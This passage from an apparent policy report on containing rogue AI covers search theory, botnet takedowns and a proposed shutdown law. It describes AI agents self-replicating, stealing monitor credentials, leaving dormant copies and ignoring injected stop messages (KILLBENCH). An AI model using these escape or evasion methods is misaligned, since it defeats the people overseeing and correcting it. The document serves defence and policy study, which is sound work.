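*Open-ended planning* is *not needed* for comparing fingerprints or weighing clues the defender already has. It is *needed but suppliable by people* for deciding which evidence to seek and how to get it. Rid and Buchanan warn that attribution gets worse when investigators have less time, so the second grade is less certain in a crisis like the one in the RAND exercise.

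Attribution does not require an AI that acts autonomously. Tools can analyse the evidence without changing anything, and people can make the requests and authorise any searches. An AI agent might search an unfamiliar system faster than people could, but it would still need their authority to enter.

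## Pursuit: following a target that moves and copies itself

During pursuit, the target can move and make a correct finding out of date, whereas the log an investigator reads today will contain the same entries tomorrow. Suppose the engineer in the haulage case checks machine A and then machine B, and finds nothing on either. The stray agent may have been on B during the first check and moved to A before the second, in which case both findings were correct at the time but the agent is still running.

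This makes pursuit seem the stage most likely to need an AI agent, because the pursuer has to keep track of the goal, notice how the target has reacted and choose the next step, perhaps hundreds of times. Vermeer's hunter/killer AI is essentially a pursuer. But since the 1970s, mathematicians have studied how to search for moving targets, and they have found that a schedule written in advance can sometimes catch even a target that is invisible and arbitrarily fast.

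### Searching a known network

The field began with a problem Parsons posed about finding a lost caver in the dark, which *Locating a robber with multiple probes* (2017) recounts. In the version most useful here, the cave is a network of connected machines. A searcher stands for anything that lets the defender hold a machine, such as isolating and wiping it. The target cannot stay on a held machine or pass through one, but between the searchers' moves it can travel any distance along unguarded routes. The defender wins when no machine could still contain the target.

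A search is measured by the largest number of machines that the defenders have to hold at once. Kirousis and Papadimitriou proved in 1985 that this number is the network's pathwidth plus one when the target is invisible.

The *pathwidth* comes from arranging the machines into a sequence of groups. Every machine must be in at least one group, any two directly connected machines must share a group, and a machine in several groups must be in consecutive ones. The pathwidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the sequence that keeps that group smallest. For three machines in a row, A–B–C, the best sequence is {A, B} and then {B, C}, so the pathwidth is one and two searchers are enough. The defenders search in the same order, first holding A and B, then releasing A while still holding B, and then taking C.

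If there are enough searchers, the target cannot escape even when it knows this whole schedule in advance, as it does in the definition given by *A polynomial bound on the pathwidth of graphs* (2025). The defenders therefore don't need to react to the target, outguess it or keep their plan secret.

Defenders usually need fewer searchers if they can see the target. Seymour and Thomas (1993) introduced this version of the game, according to *On tradeoffs between width- and fill-like graph parameters* (2018), and the number required is the network's treewidth plus one. *Treewidth* is defined like pathwidth, except that the groups can form a branching tree instead of a single line, and the groups containing a given machine must form a connected part of that tree.

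The difference can be large. In a five-layer network, for example, one machine might connect to three below it, each of those to three more, and so on, for a total of 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 machines.

Searching a single machine for an invisible target takes one searcher. Searching a machine with three below it takes two, because one has to guard the top machine while the other checks the three in turn. Each further layer adds one searcher for the same reason, so five layers take five searchers, and the pathwidth is four. Four searchers would not be enough, because each of the three main branches takes all four to search. While all four are in the second branch, nobody is guarding the top machine, and the target can slip from the third branch back into the first.

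Two searchers are enough to catch a visible target, because every tree with at least one connection has a treewidth of one. The first searcher holds the top machine and sees which branch the target is in. The second takes the top machine of that branch, which traps the target below. The first can then move to the next machine down, and the two alternate until they catch the target. This takes at most five placements, compared with 121 when the target is invisible, one for each machine.

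In the visible search, the searchers have to react to the target, because nobody can say beforehand which branch they will enter. But they follow a one-line rule, which is to put the free searcher on the next machine in the target's direction. A defender could approve that rule in advance and let a simple program apply it, so reacting to an opponent does not always require open-ended planning.

Finding the schedule that needs the fewest searchers can be hard. According to *A linear fixed parameter tractable algorithm for connected pathwidth* (2020), deciding whether a network's pathwidth is below a given number is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works for every network. But a bounded tool can do this calculation before any incident. A defender with a few extra searchers can also use a good schedule that doesn't reach the minimum.

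### Why copying changes less than it seems

When defenders cannot see the target, one that copies itself is no harder to catch than one that only moves. In both cases, they have to treat every machine the target could have reached as though it were there. A target that copies itself may be on all of those machines, but the list of suspect machines is the same, so a search schedule that is certain to catch a single unseen target also removes every copy.

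Defenders need fewer searchers when they can see the target, but copying undermines this advantage. If the target has copies in all three branches of the tree, two searchers who go down one branch leave the copies in the other two free. If the copies fill every unguarded machine as fast as a single target could have moved there, seeing them doesn't help much, and the defenders again need five searchers.

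### Where the guarantee breaks down

These results depend heavily on how the network is connected. If each of the 121 machines can contact every other one directly, the defenders have to hold all 121 at once, whether or not they can see the target. *The mixed search game against an agile and visible fugitive is monotone* (2022) describes a structure called a *bramble*, a collection of connected parts of the network, any two of which overlap or touch. If there are too few searchers to have one in every part at once, a visible target can always escape.

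The internet is closer to the fully connected network than to the tree, because most public machines can contact most others. A company can make its own network more like a tree by limiting which machines can connect to each other. Hugging Face did something similar in an emergency in July 2026 when it cut internal network access, and it then didn't have to follow every copy of the agents' software.

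The defenders also need a complete map. Suppose the tree has a 122nd machine that nobody listed, connected to one machine in the bottom layer. The target waits there while the searchers clear the first branch, then re-enters the branch after they leave. When they finish the schedule and release the top machine, the target can spread through the whole network again. In the haulage case, the supplier's backup was such an unlisted machine.

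A map for pursuing rogue AI that runs on specialised chips would have to show where those chips are. Barnett and colleagues point out that authorities must know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. They see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors, but they judge that there are not yet even functional prototypes of chips that can report their own location. They also expect international tracking to become harder the later it starts. Even a good register of data-centre chips would miss an AI that can run on household devices.

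Finally, searchers have to hold their positions. If each of the 121 placements in the invisible search has an independent 99 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99¹²¹, or about 30 per cent. The search may succeed more often than that, because a single failure might do no harm if the target is elsewhere. Defenders can also repeat the schedule. Four independent runs would give about a 75 per cent chance that at least one was flawless, though the defenders might not know which.

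Assuming that guards fail independently favors the defender, because a rogue AI could defeat many of them in the same way. At OpenAI, the agents stole credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. A defender can reduce this risk by putting the guard where the target has no access, such as in the software that runs a virtual machine instead of in the virtual machine itself. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, contained their experiments this way after seeing an AI agent rewrite its own code when its attempts failed.

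Defenders may also be able to reach some machines only through ones they have already secured. *Connected* search adds the rule that the cleared area must stay in one piece. In ordinary searches, letting the target retake cleared ground never reduces the number of searchers needed, but *From Pathwidth to Connected Pathwidth* (2010) notes that it does in connected searches on some networks. People in charge of a real response might find it hard to give up cleared ground, although a tool could calculate when doing so is worthwhile.

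### The race between copying and removal

Graph search is about whether defenders can be certain of clearing a network. They cannot be certain without a complete map, but they may still be able to remove copies faster than the target makes them.

Suppose that each copy makes another every *c* days on average and survives for *s* days on average before the defenders remove it. Over its lifetime it makes *s* ÷ *c* new copies. If both events happen at constant rates, the expected number of copies after *t* days is:

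N(t) = N(0) × e^((1/c − 1/s)t)

If a copy makes another every two days and survives for three, it makes 1.5 new copies on average, and the population grows by a factor of e^(t/6) after t days. A hundred copies become about 320 in a week. If defenders cut survival to one day, each copy makes only half a new copy on average, and the same hundred fall to about three in a week. The population shrinks as long as defenders find and remove the average copy in less than two days, even if they can't predict where the next one will appear.

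Early action helps more than these averages suggest. In the random version of the model, if a single copy makes another every two days and survives for three, on average, there is a two-thirds chance that it and all its descendants will die out, because the defenders may remove it before it copies itself. With ten copies, the chance that all ten lines die out is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2 per cent.

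The model also leaves out limits on the defenders' capacity, because a fixed survival time means that they remove more copies per day as the number of copies grows. A team that can remove at most ten copies a day breaks even at 20 copies, which produce ten new ones a day. It will probably win against 15 copies, but against 30 it will probably fall further behind every day. A rule that automatically removes any program matching a known pattern does not have this limit, but it works only while the copies match the pattern.

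*An efficient curing policy for epidemics on graphs* (2014) adds the structure of the network to this race. It models an infection that spreads between connected machines while a controller, who can see everything that has happened so far, divides a limited budget of cures among the machines. The outcome depends on the network's *CutWidth*, which is defined by placing the machines in a line and counting the connections that cross each gap. The CutWidth is the largest of these counts, for the ordering that makes that largest count as small as possible.

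If the CutWidth is much smaller than the budget, the controller can end the infection quickly by following a policy written in advance. *A lower bound on the performance of dynamic curing policies* (2015) considers networks whose CutWidth is close to the maximum, with a budget that grows more slowly than the number of machines. If every machine starts infected, the expected time to clear the network grows exponentially with its size, whatever policy the controller follows. *When is a network epidemic hard to eliminate?* (2015) extends the need for a large budget to all networks whose CutWidth grows in proportion to their size, provided no machine has more than a fixed number of connections.

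"Whatever policy" includes any policy an AI agent could devise. If the defenders on such a network can't remove enough copies, an agent that plans better will also fail, unless it removes copies faster or cuts connections. This is a serious objection to the idea that pursuit is mainly a matter of outwitting the target.

### Resetting machines without looking

So far the defenders have had to find each copy before removing it. They could instead reset machines at intervals without knowing whether the target is there. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analyses this approach as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource, such as a server or a password. Either player can take control at any moment by making a move, which carries a penalty, but neither finds out who was in control until they move. A player's score is the share of time they are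 in control minus their average penalty for moving.

If neither player learns anything about the other's timing during the game, a defender with a given number of resets should space them equally from a random starting point. This beats every other strategy that draws the gaps between resets independently from one fixed distribution. For example, if the defender wipes a server every 24 hours and the attacker breaks in once a day at a time unrelated to the wipe, each controls the server for half the day on average.

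A fixed schedule does badly if the attacker can discover its timing. An attacker who learns that the server is wiped at midnight can return five minutes later and control it for more than 99 per cent of the day. The defender can prevent this by choosing the gaps between wipes at random from an exponential distribution, because the attacker then can't use the time since the last wipe to predict the next one. The attacker's best response is to move at regular intervals and ignore what it has learned. If both sides move once a day on average, the attacker controls the server for 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the time.

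Resetting more often makes a bigger difference. With random resets averaging one an hour, an attacker who breaks in once a day controls the server only about 4 per cent of the time. Van Dijk and colleagues show that if the defender's moves take far fewer resources than the attacker's, the defender can reset so often that a rational attacker gives up. They suggest using virtual machines to reduce the resources each reset takes.

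A rogue AI might not give up so readily. Guan and colleagues argue that a program running on stolen computing power pays nothing extra for each new machine it takes over, so the defender may never be able to make returning too expensive. The defender also has to close the way in when resetting a machine. If the supplier in the haulage case wipes a server every hour but leaves the stolen password valid, the agent can log back in.

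Laszka, Horvath and colleagues (2014) observe in *FlipThem* that the basic game has only one resource, whereas real systems have many. If a target has copies on two servers and the defender wipes them one at a time, the remaining copy can retake the wiped server each time. Wiping both at once would prevent this, but the business would lose the use of both servers for a while.

A fixed timetable works well when the target cannot learn it, or when resets take so little effort and happen so often that learning it hardly helps. A random timetable is just as easy to automate. With either one, people approve the resets beforehand and a program carries them out, so the defender does not need an AI agent. But any information about the opponent improves a player's results, and van Dijk and colleagues advise defenders to monitor their systems closely as well as reset them.

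### The chase after Conficker

Defenders have already pursued a program that spread across millions of machines they did not own. The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and infected Windows computers. Each day, the infected computers used the date to generate a new list of 250 domain names, identical on every machine, and tried to contact them for instructions. Whoever ran the worm had to register only one name on that day's list to regain contact.

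Researchers worked out the formula and could then calculate every future list. Early in 2009, security companies, Microsoft, academics and the organisations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked the names before the worm's operators could use them. The group was in effect following a fixed search schedule that covered every name the operators could choose, so it did not need to see them or guess their next move.

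The operators responded with a version that, from 1 April 2009, generated 50,000 names a day across more than 100 top-level domains, many of them national. Each infected computer tried 500 of the names, so a single name that the group missed could have let the operators reach about 1 per cent of those computers in a day. A program could calculate the longer list as easily as the shorter one, but it was hard to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to block the names, which people did through calls, emails and personal contacts.

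The new version could also pass updates directly from one infected computer to another, which blocking names could not prevent. The operators sent out another update this way in April 2009. In a review published in 2011, the group said its greatest success was keeping the operators from taking control of the infected computers, and its greatest failure was being unable to clean up those computers.

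Conficker is evidence that people with ordinary software can pursue a target globally for years while its operators change tactics. But those operators took weeks to change tactics, and the defenders could use the formula to list every name in advance. A rogue AI could choose a new way to communicate at any time, without a formula. Nobody could have calculated in advance the single-use addresses that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026.

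### How well AI systems can copy themselves

An AI agent can copy only its software or also its model's weights. The July 2026 agents copied their software but not the weights, so OpenAI could still stop them all. If an agent also copies its weights and can run them, each copy can keep working without the original, and it matters much more whether defenders can remove copies faster than the agent makes them.

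Researchers first treated self-replicating AI as a possibility to prepare for. In 2024, METR's analysis of "rogue replication" described AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. The next year, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering four abilities: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights, setting up a copy on new computers, and keeping it there. They tested five leading models and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat, though the models succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving quickly. RepliBench scored the components separately and did not test whether a model could complete the whole sequence.

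By May 2026, AI models could hack into another machine and set up a working model there under easy conditions. For *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a Palisade Research study, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents this task in a test network. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81 per cent. Both Claude models installed a separate open-weight model because they had no access to their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single data-centre chip, copied its own weights in 33 per cent of attempts.

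Air and colleagues also started one copy of Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada and left it alone. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the copy in Finland spread to India, where the researchers ended the test. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

The targets were much easier than most real ones. Each had one simple, deliberate flaw and no security software, and the agents knew which machine to attack. The researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding vulnerable machines with powerful enough chips. The 30 to 60 minutes each copy took is therefore closer to a lower limit than a realistic interval between copies. If real intervals were nearly that short, defenders would have to remove the average copy within about an hour to stop the number growing, and the time people need to decide would become critical.

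Guan and colleagues tested how their worm spread through a more varied network of 33 simulated machines, again with deliberate weaknesses. Over 15 seven-day runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run and reached up to seven generations. If it had grown at a steady rate from one machine, it would have doubled about every 1.6 days, though it probably spread faster at first and slowed as it ran out of easy targets. Copies on weak machines sent their questions to copies on machines with powerful chips, and switched to another if one disappeared. Guan and colleagues conclude that removing some machines would not stop the worm, because surviving copies could retake machines that defenders had cleaned. Graph search likewise implies that defenders should keep holding cleaned machines until no infected neighbour can reach them.

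In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic suggested in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be months away from being able to spread across much cheaper hardware, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. They expected the number of copies to take days to double, which is slow, but warned that defenders could not stop such an AI by disabling any single machine.

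Zhou and Freeman ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 TV boxes at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). At that speed, a 300-token answer takes about 13 minutes. In a separate test with eight simulated devices, GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model that completed the whole copying process, reaching all eight devices in four of five trials. GLM-5.2 is too large to run on such devices, so it ran on a separate server. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate.

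Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers had engineered the test to succeed by telling the programs to spread and leaving the target machines without a login (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). These are fair criticisms of the test as evidence that such an AI is imminent, and Zhou and Freeman treat its success rate as an upper limit. But Air and colleagues have shown separately that models can break in and then copy themselves on larger machines. Doing all of this with a model that fits on the cheap devices is still untested.

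Copies may also diverge, which would weaken rules that look for a known pattern. Air and colleagues found that their agents transferred files and configured new machines differently from one run to the next, even with the same model. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) shows that very small language models can evolve by copying their weights with mutations and competing with one another. It is still too expensive and technically difficult for a large model to reproduce by training its offspring. Even so, a defender would do better to look for things every copy needs, such as computing power and somewhere to send its requests, than for a particular file.

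All these experiments measure copying much better than survival. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) does test survival to some extent, using an automated process that periodically scales down an agent's deployed services, but that process does not search for copies or change its methods. Without knowing how long copies survive against real defenders, nobody can tell whether a real outbreak would grow or shrink.

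### Grades for pursuit

Pursuit combines two kinds of work that need different grades of agency. *Coverage* means holding, blocking or resetting everything the target could use, under rules people set beforehand. *Improvised tracking* means working out where the target has gone when no list or rule covers its latest move.

| Capacity | Coverage by fixed rules | Improvised tracking |
|---|---|---|
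| Persistence | Needed but suppliable by fixed rules and records | Needed but suppliable by people |
| Open-ended planning | Not needed once the rules exist | Needed but suppliable by people against a slow-changing target |
| Autonomous action | Needed but suppliable by fixed rules | Needed but suppliable by people against a slow-changing target |

The grades for coverage are fairly reliable where defenders have a complete map of the machines and control over them. A company can meet both conditions on its own network more easily than a government can across the internet. People still have to write the rules and revise them when they fail, as the Conficker Working Group did, but between revisions a program can apply them without planning.

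For improvised tracking, the grades depend on how fast the target changes its methods relative to how fast people can respond. The agent in the haulage case moved once a day, so an engineer with a current case file could follow it. If a target finds a new kind of hiding place every few minutes, people can't list its moves in advance or approve each response in time. Open-ended planning and autonomous action would then be graded *needed in the AI itself*, and so would persistence if the record changed too quickly for anyone to hand it over.

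That case is the strongest support so far for the claim that interdiction requires an AI agent, but it applies only when the defenders also cannot fall back on coverage, for example by cutting off a whole section of the network and resetting it. An AI agent could not fully make up for missing access or capacity, since it would need permission to enter the same machines and would still have to remove copies faster than the target made them.

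## Takedown: ending the target's ability to run

A defender who knows where a rogue AI is running may still be unable to stop it, because takedown depends heavily on who controls the machines, accounts and networks it uses. In the haulage case, two decisions were enough: the supplier could suspend its own machines, and the model's provider could cancel the key. If the agent had moved to a stranger's server abroad, the engineer might have known its exact address but still needed someone else to switch the server off.

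### The main means

Defenders have five main ways to stop a program they have found:

| Means | Who has to act | Usual authority | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts and cancelling keys | Cloud company, model provider or other service | Terms of service or a court order | Yes, usually within minutes |
| Redirecting or seizing servers | Hosting company, domain registry or police | Court order or police powers | Yes, though the operator will probably have noticed |
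| Deleting software remotely | Machine's owner, software supplier or police | Owner's consent, a contract or a warrant | Only if someone kept a copy |
| Isolating networks | Network's owner or internet provider | Ownership, a contract or emergency law | Yes, but not the harm from the interruption |
| Cutting power | Operator of the data centre or the grid | Ownership or emergency law | Yes, but not the harm from the blackout |

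Redirecting a server means changing where its traffic goes, so that programs trying to reach the attacker's machine reach the defender's instead.

Cancelling a key stops every copy of the AI that relies on it, wherever it runs, but has no effect on an AI that runs its own weights. Cutting power stops whatever a machine is running but leaves its disk intact, so the AI may start again when the power returns. Deletion removes the software, but it can also destroy evidence or a program that somebody needed.

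Barnett and colleagues consider a shutdown relatively straightforward if the AI is only in data centres. If it has spread widely across personal computers, they are unsure whether a shutdown is technically feasible. They suggest research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulses, and using cyber weapons that reach a very large number of machines. All three would hurt many uninvolved people. Better planning by a defending agent might reduce the damage somewhat, but a government would still have to decide whether to accept the rest.

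### Three botnets

A botnet is a network of computers that someone has infected and controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Botnet takedowns are the closest precedent for removing a rogue AI from other people's machines, although botnets have human operators and their software does not plan.

TrickBot had infected more than a million devices since 2016, and criminals used it to steal bank logins and install ransomware. On 22 September 2020, somebody sent the infected computers a new configuration file that changed the address of their control server to 127.0.0.1, which a computer uses to reach itself. Any machine that accepted the file lost contact with the criminals. The *Washington Post* later attributed the operation to the US military's Cyber Command. In October, Microsoft and several partners obtained an order from a federal court in Virginia, partly by arguing that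 TrickBot infringed the copyright in Microsoft's software. They then worked with hosting companies to disable the control servers.

Microsoft initially identified 69 TrickBot servers, and the partners disabled 62 of them. The criminals tried to bring 59 new ones online, and the partners disabled all but one. By 18 October, they had disabled 120 of 128 servers, or 94 per cent. Of the remaining eight, one was a new server and seven were infected internet-connected devices that the criminals were using as servers. These devices have no hosting company to switch them off. The court order did not clean the infected computers, and TrickBot's operators went on to rebuild.

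Police went further against Emotet, a botnet whose operators installed other criminals' malware for a fee. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) announced that authorities from eight countries had taken control of its infrastructure in January 2021. The operation followed a two-year investigation, according to DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021). OCCRP's *Europol* (2021) reports that it involved several hundred servers and that Ukrainian police identified two suspects. The authorities also redirected the infected machines to their own servers, according to The Record's *Global Operation Takes Down Part of Emotet, ‘World’s Most Dangerous Malware’*. US prosecutors estimated that Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers since April 2020.

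Emotet's software routinely fetched updates from its control servers, so German federal police used those servers to distribute a replacement with a timer. At midday on 25 April 2021, the replacement removed the entries that made Emotet start with Windows and then shut itself down. The three-month wait gave police time to identify infected machines and owners time to look for other malicious software, which the replacement did not remove.

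In November 2021, computers infected with TrickBot began installing a new version of Emotet. By early 2022, the security company Lumen had counted about 130,000 machines infected with Emotet. The timed removal seems to have worked, but Emotet's operators still had their code and skills, and TrickBot, which an earlier takedown had only partly disrupted, gave them a way to distribute the new version.

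PlugX was a spying program. US prosecutors said the Chinese government had paid a hacking group to develop it. One version spread through USB drives and kept contacting a server address that the hackers no longer controlled. Sekoia, a French security company, bought that address for $7 in 2023. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, and Sekoia and French police worked out how to send it. The FBI tested the command to check that it had no other effects. The FBI then removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks between August 2024 and January 2025, under nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania.

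At least 45,000 US internet addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. One computer can use several addresses, so the figures do not show what share of the infected computers the FBI cleaned. The command could not reach computers that stayed offline, and copies on USB drives could start new infections later.

| Operation | What people did | What ran automatically | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
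| TrickBot, 2020 | Found the servers, won a court order, persuaded hosting companies | Infected computers accepted a false server address | Some servers, the infected computers and the operators |
| Emotet, 2021 | Investigated for two years, seized servers, wrote and scheduled the removal | Infected computers fetched the replacement, which removed Emotet on a set date | Other malicious software and some of the operators |
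| PlugX, 2024–25 | Took over the address, tested the command, obtained warrants | Infected computers received the delete command when they made contact | Offline computers and USB drives |

People planned all three operations over weeks or years. The automatic steps, authorised in advance, let a small team reach thousands or millions of machines without deciding what to do about each one. No published account of these operations mentions an AI agent.

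The defenders had a large advantage, though, because the malicious software took commands from a server, so whoever controlled the server could make the software stop. A rogue AI that makes its own decisions has no reason to include such a command channel.

### Telling an AI agent to stop

AI agents read text from their surroundings, and some follow instructions they find there. Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested whether a defender could use this weakness to stop an agent without access to its model or the computer running it.

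The KILLBENCH benchmark gives web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests in eight areas, including harassment, misinformation and the collection of personal data. The second page each agent opens contains a message meant to stop it. The main measure is how many agents stop as soon as they reach the message, before doing any harm, excluding those that refuse the request on their own.

Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of message across 13 combinations of model and set-up. On average, a message selected by an automated search stopped 47 per cent of agents, a handwritten instruction stopped 46 per cent, a notice citing computer-crime laws stopped 23 per cent, and a string of characters optimised against a different model stopped 4 per cent. Results varied widely between models. The best single combination reached 98 per cent, but one model stopped only 9 per cent of the time on average across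 all the messages.

The method did much worse against agents instructed beforehand to ignore such messages, with the best message stopping 16 per cent of them. A rogue AI that wanted to keep running could give itself the same instruction. Developers also try to make their models ignore commands hidden in web pages, because criminals use such commands to hijack agents. Any success would probably make stop messages less effective too.

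These figures are upper limits, because KILLBENCH guarantees that the agent sees the message. In practice, a defender would have to guess where the agent would look. Lee and colleagues also ran each combination only once, on models less capable than newer ones.

The messages also disrupted harmless tasks. Agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 completed 79 per cent of 250 such tasks without a message, but only 22 per cent with the message from the automated search and less than 1 per cent with the handwritten instruction. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting the messages to sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk downloads. That would reduce the disruption for the same reason that decoys reduce false alarms.

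A stop message needs no agency from the defender, because a site owner writes it once and leaves it in place. It could be an easy first attempt against a stray agent like the one in the haulage case. If the AI resists, the defender would need a method that works without the AI's cooperation.

### Software that hunts other software

One such method is to send a program to find and delete the target. Someone tried this in August 2003, a week after the Blaster worm began spreading through a flaw in Windows. The new worm, Welchia, entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. Its author also programmed it to remove itself in 2004.

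Welchia searched for new machines by sending so many test messages that it overloaded networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems and the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network, and in September it shut down the system that the State Department used to check visa applicants. Nobody had authorised it to enter those computers, and nobody could call it back.

Welchia shows how little intelligence a hunter needs. It acted autonomously and persisted for months, but it followed fixed rules and did no open-ended planning. Those rules were enough because Blaster was the same on every machine. They also contributed to the harm, because Welchia could not detect that it was overloading a network and slow down. A person watching a trial run would probably have seen the problem.

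In 2017, the US military's research agency DARPA announced a programme to hunt botnets more carefully, called Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS). DARPA argued that cleaning up infections by hand took too long at that scale, and that existing counter-attack software was too imprecise and unpredictable. It divided the work into three parts:

- *Finding infected networks* meant scanning the internet to identify networks with infected devices and the software those devices ran.
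- *Gaining access* meant preparing ways into those networks through publicly known vulnerabilities, without disrupting legitimate use.
- *Neutralising the infection* meant sending in software agents that would move through a network on their own, find the botnet's software and disable it with few side effects.

A bounded tool can do the scanning, because scanning repeats the same measurements at each address. Developers can use automated tools to prepare ways to break in, and test them in a laboratory beforehand. DARPA required autonomy mainly for neutralising the infection. A router usually hides the devices in a home or office from outside, so the operators could not know in advance what the software would find, nor could they guide it by hand through many thousands of networks at once.

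DARPA published much more about these aims than about the results. Contractors developed techniques for the separate parts, but DARPA has not announced that HACCS software ever cleaned up a live botnet. The programme shows that DARPA expected to need autonomy inside unfamiliar networks, but provides little evidence that autonomous removal works there. It also doesn't show whether the software would need open-ended planning or just a longer list of rules than Welchia had.

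More recent work automates part of a takedown without releasing a program that spreads from machine to machine on its own. *Hitchhiking Vaccine* (Zhang et al., Georgia Tech, 2025) describes ECHO, a tool that analyses malware and works out how to disable it through its own update mechanism. It succeeded for 523 of 702 malicious Android programs. ECHO automates the kind of preparation that people did for Emotet, but they would still need legal permission to use the result.

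The need for legal permission seriously constrains any defender that pursues a rogue AI. Since 2016, a single US warrant has been able to cover infected computers in five or more court districts, but it gives no authority over machines abroad. If the defender uses a program that chooses its own route, the program could move onto a computer in another country without anyone having decided that it should.

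### Why some copies survive

Suppose defenders try to clean 1,000 infected machines and succeed on each with a probability of 99 per cent. On average, they leave:

1,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 10

If defenders have a 99 per cent chance of cleaning each of 1,000 machines, and failures are independent, their chance of cleaning them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. To have a 50 per cent chance of cleaning them all, they would need to succeed on each machine 99.93 per cent of the time.

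If a takedown leaves ten of 1,000 copies running, those ten may be enough to restart the outbreak. Assuming steady growth, the worm that Guan and colleagues tested would have doubled about every 1.6 days. At that rate, ten copies would become 1,000 again in about 11 days if they could find enough vulnerable machines.

A second attempt's failures are usually related to the first's. A computer that was switched off on Monday may be off on Tuesday too, and repeated attempts won't clean a backup that nobody has listed. If the failures were unrelated, a second attempt on all 1,000 machines would leave only 0.1 infected on average. But if five of the ten machines still infected after the first attempt were missed for lasting reasons like these, repeating the same procedure would leave those five infected.

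An AI agent could investigate why each of the ten resisted, but so could an engineer, probably within a few days. Failing on 1 per cent of Emotet's 1.6 million computers, however, would leave 16,000, too many for a team to examine one by one. The team could still use tools to sort the failures by cause, then write a new rule for each common cause. An agent would have the clearest advantage if there were thousands of failures, each with a different cause.

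Defenders can avoid much of this problem if every copy depends on something they control, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. If a rogue AI relies on a commercial model, the provider can stop it more effectively by cutting off access than defenders can by deleting copies one by one.

### Containing before neutralising

Gruetzemacher also proposes cutting off what the copies depend on, to contain a rogue AI before anyone tries to eliminate it. He lists five things an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and power. The list runs roughly from the least to the most damaging to shut down.

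More damaging measures require higher authority. The mildest affect at most a single data centre, and the operator may be able to take them on its own. More severe incidents could require officials to close groups of data centres or sections of a network. Shutting down power and production could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher reserves it for an imminent threat to human control and would require the highest political approval. Each measure against an adversary stays in place until somebody verifies that lifting it is safe.

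Containment works only if the rogue AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a sophisticated system might have spread to consumer devices instead, and that it could also leave dormant copies. In his example, an AI divides its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that governments are lifting the restrictions, the program reassembles the AI and gives it a prompt written before the shutdown.

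The waiting program would need almost no intelligence, because the AI would have done the planning beforehand. The revived AI would probably be very slow, as Gruetzemacher concedes and Zhou and Freeman's test on TV boxes suggests. But it might not need those devices for long if data centres were coming back online.

Defenders can search for such copies while the restrictions are in force, or replace the affected hardware, which is safer but far more expensive. They can also restart systems in a limited "safe mode" and check them before restoring full service. If a technician in the haulage case had restored the backup on an isolated machine, they could have seen it try to contact a language model before it did anything else. Gruetzemacher thinks Vermeer's hunter/killer AI would be more useful for this later work than for containment, because it cannot immediately cut off what a rogue AI runs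 on.

However, successful containment weakens the case for using an AI agent to hunt the target. Once the target can no longer spread, people can take days over decisions they would otherwise have to make in minutes. The pressure to use an agent returns if the containment restrictions are so harmful that society cannot wait for a slow search.

### A legal power to order a shutdown

A government may need a company's help to contain an AI, but the company may hesitate to switch off a profitable product. To address this problem, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill called the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026.

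The bill would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. It would cover companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it.

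Covered incidents include an AI sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Unintended conduct also counts if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. After determining that an incident has occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

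The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and activity data. This keeps the evidence and makes the shutdown reversible, but the order then contains the AI without eliminating it, so someone has to guard the weights.

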